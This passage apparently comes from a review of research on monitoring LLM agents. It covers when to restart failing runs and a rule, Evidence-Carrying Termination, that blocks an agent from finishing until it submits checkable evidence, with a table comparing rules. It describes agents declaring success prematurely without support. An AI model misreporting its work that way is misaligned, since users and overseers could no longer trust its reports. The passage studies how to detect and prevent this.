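These results apply to restarts from scratch with monitors that read text. Srinivasan and colleagues note that monitors of internal activations, or restarts that keep earlier edits, may do better. The results also don't cover restarts after the agent has quit, which Zheng and colleagues used, because those don't interrupt a live run.

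Restarting from scratch can help if it's done at the right moment. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) measured the chance of success from successive points in failed runs. Where restarting looked better than continuing, the agent succeeded in 39% of 240 new attempts, against an estimated 26% for continuing. Restarting every run at step 10 would have lowered the success rate by 7 percentage points. But the measurements came from runs already known to have failed, and a monitor on a live run doesn't have that information.

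### Requiring evidence before an agent can finish

The monitors above are meant to stop hopeless runs. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) instead proposes a rule to prevent an agent from declaring success too soon. Under this rule, called Evidence-Carrying Termination, an agent can finish only if it submits evidence for every part of its answer.

Suppose a user asks for a shop's total sales in March. The agent has to give the total, identify the tool results it used, and name the calculation. A program then checks that those tool calls succeeded, that they cover the right shop and dates, and that repeating the calculation gives the same total. If any check fails, the agent has to continue.

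Liu tested this rule on 22 tasks, such as looking up values and comparing periods. The agent started each task three times from a point where it already had all the evidence and three times from a point where some was missing. The other rules were a simple critic, the same critic inside a controller that could try to recover, and a language model that read the whole run. The last row of the table shows the scores of a rule that never lets the agent finish, and isn't from the experiment.

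| Rule | Premature endings (of 66) | Supported completions (of 132) | Wrongly told to continue (of 66) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple critic | 47 | 84 | 0 |
| Critic with controller | 40 | 92 | 0 |
| Language model reading the whole run | 18 | 64 | 21 |
| Evidence-Carrying Termination | 0 | 97 | 0 |
| Never stop | 0 | 0 | 66 |

A rule that never stops the agent ties with Evidence-Carrying Termination for the best possible score if only premature endings count. The language model also scores much better than the controller on this measure, although it completed 28 fewer tasks and kept the agent working in 21 of the 66 cases where the agent already had what it needed. An evaluation of a completion check therefore has to include cases where the agent should stop and report how often the check wrongly makes it continue.

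Evidence-Carrying Termination did well on both measures. It had 97 supported completions, against 92 for the controller. That difference is too small to show that it completes more tasks, but it suggests that the stricter check didn't prevent many valid endings. The agent took 0.9 more turns per run than with the controller and used about 4,650 more tokens, which cost an extra quarter of a cent.

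The perfect score on premature endings is partly due to the design of the test. Liu generated the tasks artificially and introduced specific faults, such as a missing answer or evidence about the wrong item, many of which the program checks for. On three kinds of fault outside the original design, the rule still had no premature endings in 18 runs, compared with 6 for the controller.

The method also depends on a trusted list of what a complete answer must contain and which calculations are allowed. If the list omits a requirement, the program will approve an answer that doesn't meet it. The program will also accept false data from a tool. Writing such a list is practical for a sales total, but users often can't write one in advance for a request to improve a codebase.
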